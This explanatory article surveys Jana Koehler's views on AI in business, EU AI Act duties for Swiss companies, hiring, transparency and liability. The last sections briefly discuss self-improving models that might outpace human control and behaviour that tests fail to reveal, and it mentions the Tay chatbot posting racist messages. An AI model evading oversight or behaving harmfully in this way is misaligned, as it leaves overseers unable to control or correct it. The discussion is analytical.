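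Her research group was looking into this with UMB, an IT service provider in Cham, using a prototype assistant for a help desk. The group first divided the help desk's work into small steps, such as identifying the problem, checking whether someone had already solved a similar one, determining whether a critical system had failed or an employee had only forgotten a password, and finding the best person to deal with it. The assistant would then open a ticket, solve simple problems itself, and pass urgent and difficult ones straight to an expert. It would need help from staff at first and learn to handle more requests over time.

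Koehler expected AI to change how people and machines divide work. She also described a program that answered harsh messages just as harshly, so its makers had to withdraw it after 24 hours. This was probably Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in March 2016. She said companies had to keep the use of such services under control because "otherwise the risk is far too great."

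IT Magazine published a longer interview with her on 10 June 2017 about the effects of AI on the economy, research, society and politics. The headline quotes her as saying that Switzerland had "underestimated the importance of artificial intelligence for a very long time". In February she had complained about a lack of resources.

### More than fifty plans

Participants in the Lucerne course write "AI Action Plans", in which they examine a promising use of AI in their own organisation. There were more than 50 of these plans by early 2026, when Koehler and Brandes described a selection in KMU-Magazin. They wrote that AI was already having a noticeable effect in marketing, customer service, operational planning and the movement of goods within companies. Few companies were using it for strategic decisions.

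The table shows some of the cases. The last column, which is not from the article, distinguishes between searching a model and learning from data.

| Organisation | What it looked into | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal institution | Sharing out work evenly among a limited staff | Searching a model |
| Media company | Planning shifts for employees in several countries | Searching a model |
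| Farm | Planning crop rotation for higher yields and more biodiversity | Searching a model |
| Speciality chemicals company | Predicting how much of certain substances it will need | Learning from data |
| Medical technology company | Checking every product by camera instead of taking samples | Learning from data |
| Companies in competitive markets | Identifying customers who may be about to leave | Learning from data |

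Koehler and Brandes concluded that many of the cases belong to known classes of decision and optimisation problems that researchers have already solved, and that AI now makes these solutions easier to apply. They expected that companies would soon be able to buy products they could configure and connect to their existing systems with manageable effort. This is more optimistic than Koehler's view in 2017, when adapting the software was the main obstacle.

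The cantonal institution's problem is a good example. Suppose two employees have to share five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 days. An obvious method is to assign the longest jobs first, always to whoever has less work so far, but this gives one employee seven days of work and the other five. The best solution gives one employee both three-day jobs and the other all the two-day jobs, so each works six days. Researchers have studied such problems for decades, and a solver finds the answer immediately.

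But someone at the institution still has to write down who is qualified for which job, who works part-time and what counts as a fair workload, which can be a lot of work for a small organisation. The conclusion also fits the learning cases less well, because even though researchers know good methods for predicting demand, whether a forecast is accurate enough depends on the company's data.

The plans are better evidence of what Swiss organisations want from AI than of what they have gained from it. The participants were looking for valuable uses, and most of the cases are investigations. The article contains no measured savings, and Koehler and Brandes note that many companies are still at an early stage.

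They give customer satisfaction as the reason for the handover from chatbot to human adviser. According to a summary of the article, which credits Brandes and Koehler for its text, AI gives managers reliable information faster but doesn't replace their responsibility for strategy. This claim comes from a question-and-answer section that an editor may have written.

### What the EU AI Act means for a Swiss company

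A search found no statement in which Koehler judges the EU AI Act. In the 2026 article, she and Brandes discuss what the Act means in practice for Swiss companies. Their example is a medical technology company that checked how far the Act applies to its products and what role the company would have under the rules. According to the summary, companies should settle governance questions early, especially if they use sensitive data or automated decisions.

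The article doesn't include the company's answer, but a likely one can be inferred from the Act. The inference below is not Koehler's opinion.

Suppose the company is based in Lucerne and makes an ultrasound device with AI software that marks suspicious tissue. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also apply if only the system's output is used in the EU, for instance if a Swiss laboratory uses AI to analyse images for a hospital in Munich.

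The company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Lucerne company is the provider, and a hospital that buys the device is a deployer. If the company bought the software from a supplier and sold it under its own name as part of its device, it would still have the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

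AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess the device before it goes on sale. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so the tissue-marking software would be high-risk. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest risk class can declare that they meet the rules without an outside check, so AI in these devices is not high-risk under this rule.

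The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital has to follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system and watch how it performs.

In a separate entry, Koehler and Brandes describe a medical technology company, possibly the same one, that wanted to replace manual spot checks with AI that inspects every item by camera. The inspection software is probably not high-risk, even if the device the company sells is, because the software stays in the factory and is not part of the device. If the factory is in Switzerland, the Act may not apply to the inspection, because the company uses both the software and its results there. In a German factory, the company would be a deployer.

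Two changes could make the inspection system high-risk. The camera might take on a safety function, such as stopping a press when someone's hand is in the way, in a machine that needs an independent assessment. Or the company might use the pictures to evaluate its workers' performance, which falls under the AI Act's rules on employment. Medical device law requires manufacturers to control the quality of their production, so a camera that misses defects can get the company into legal trouble even if the AI Act doesn't apply.

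### Hiring

Koehler and Brandes are most cautious about using AI in human resources. They write that companies can often use it there, but that it raises many ethical and data protection concerns. They still call filling vacancies a promising application.

Their three examples would probably fare differently under the EU AI Act, which lists recruitment as a high-risk area:

- A financial services company wanted to predict how long it would take to fill a vacancy. This says nothing about individual applicants, so it is probably not high-risk.
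- An energy company built a prototype that writes better job advertisements and appeals more effectively to certain personality types. A tool that only improves the wording is probably not high-risk either, but the Act specifically mentions systems that place targeted job advertisements.
- An IT company looked into using AI to match people to jobs by their skills and cultural fit. If the system evaluates applicants, it is very likely high-risk.

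The third case also shows why the concerns are hard to address with technology alone. A company can check whether applicants have a certificate, but "cultural fit" depends on whom it has hired before. A system that learns from those hiring decisions may repeat their biases.

### Dates and German supervision

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies need to check the amended timetable before planning around the original dates.

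Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name the authorities that supervise the rules. Its draft law of September 2025 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Under the draft, authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices would also supervise the AI in them.

### Machines that people can recognise

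Koehler came closest to supporting a specific rule in her 2021 handbook chapter, where she asked whether people should always be able to recognise a talking machine as a machine and wrote that requiring this seemed justified on ethical grounds. She based this on the 2019 guidelines of an expert group set up by the European Commission, which call for transparency and fairness. In her view, voice assistants did not appear to meet these standards. She also criticised companies for mostly using female voices that stay friendly and submissive in every situation, saying this affects how people see women.

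The chapter probably predates the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. The Act now contains a similar rule requiring providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Koehler's support for the principle doesn't show what she thinks of the Act as a whole.

### Control and responsibility

Koehler treats risk mainly as something that companies should measure and control. In *Business Process Innovation with Artificial Intelligence*, Koehler (2018) identified sources of risk and outlined a way to quantify and control the operational risk that AI creates. Operational risk, a term from banking, is the risk of loss from faulty processes or systems, human error or outside events. An example would be a help desk assistant that sends an urgent request to the wrong person.

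In 2021 she added that a technology's benefits and risks depend on where it is used, and that people can only deal with them there. The same mistake by an image recognition program may be harmless in a photo album but dangerous in a car. The EU AI Act similarly sorts systems by their use. This approach works less well for general-purpose models, because their developers can't foresee every use. The Act has separate rules for these models.

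Koehler also asked whether an AI system should be liable for its own mistakes. Her example was a self-driving car about to have an accident. A human driver acts more or less unconsciously and can hardly remember their thoughts afterwards, while the car calculates its decision. The developers therefore have to decide in advance how the car should weigh the possible outcomes. Koehler pointed to the Moral Machine, an online experiment by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people vote on what a car should do when it can't avoid an accident. In her view, the technology makes us examine ourselves and consider what a life is worth.

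She didn't say who should be liable. Wolfgang Wahlster, her predecessor at DFKI, had said in a 2015 interview with Computerwoche that a doctor who follows a computer's advice and harms a patient is liable, and can't blame the computer any more than a misprint in a textbook. He concluded that a system must be able to explain its suggestions. In his view, the operator of a nuclear power plant shouldn't carry out an emergency shutdown without understanding why the computer recommends it. If the computer is right, following this rule would leave the plant running when it should be shut down.

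### Superintelligence and the German debate

A search found no statement by Koehler on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. She came closest in the 2021 chapter, where she left open the question about machines that pursue their own goals. She called this a recurring controversy in art and AI research, and mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a machine turns against people in pursuit of its goals. She neither endorsed nor rejected the scenario.

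Her silence on extinction is not evidence that she dismisses the danger, because an introduction for readers from the arts or an article for people who run companies doesn't need to include a view on it.

Two other heads of DFKI have been more outspoken. In the 2015 interview, Wahlster said the idea that AI could become independent and threaten humanity was science fiction. He argued that AI was better than people at finding regularities in large amounts of data, but had very little common sense or social intelligence and was less capable than a preschool child in everyday matters. For example, he said no AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He also argued that researchers wanted to build assistants and had no interest in copying human beings.

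Wahlster did take other dangers seriously. He named programming errors, misuse by terrorists and other criminals, and cyberattacks, which people may not notice at once because the systems are so complex.

His best argument was that being superhuman at one task doesn't make a system generally intelligent. In 2015 this was a good reason to doubt that superintelligence was close, but it is much weaker now that a single language model can plan, write programs and prove theorems. His argument about researchers' intentions is weaker still, because a system can cause harm its developers didn't intend.

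Antonio Krüger, who succeeded Koehler, gave an interview to the technology site ComputerBase in June 2023. According to its headline, as reproduced in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023), the interview explains why AI will not wipe out humanity. It also covered the actual risks of AI and what sensible regulation would look like. Saarland University (2025) quoted Krüger from an interview with the broadcaster BR24 as saying that AI could create a great deal of value, "also for us here in Europe", which is a reason to develop AI but doesn't address whether people can control it.

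The debate became more urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could paralyse large parts of the internet or help terrorists build biological weapons, and called on the US government to steer AI research. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, Reinboth wrote in *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt*, an article in the German magazine Krautreporter. Reinboth told readers they needn't be afraid and that Amodei had other reasons for his demand. But he confirmed that Anthropic was working on language models that improve themselves. One of the company's researchers had just resigned because he considered the work too dangerous.

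Self-improvement is the strongest reason to take the warnings seriously. Wahlster based his reassurance on what AI could not yet do, but a system that improves itself might overcome those limits faster than people learn to control it.

Daniela Gerd tom Markotten has led the Hasso Plattner Institute for IT research in Potsdam since August 2026. In response to the warnings, she demanded that technology companies open their systems to outside checks, as Dornig reported on 24 September in *Managerin fordert von Techbossen* (2026). She also proposed a supervisory body for the American companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026).

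Her proposal makes sense whether or not the worst warnings are right. As long as the systems are closed, the public has to rely on companies that may gain from exaggerating the danger or playing it down. Inspectors would still face the problem Koehler described in 2021, that people can't examine a neural network's connections and tell what it has learned. They would have to rely largely on testing how a system behaves, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to try.
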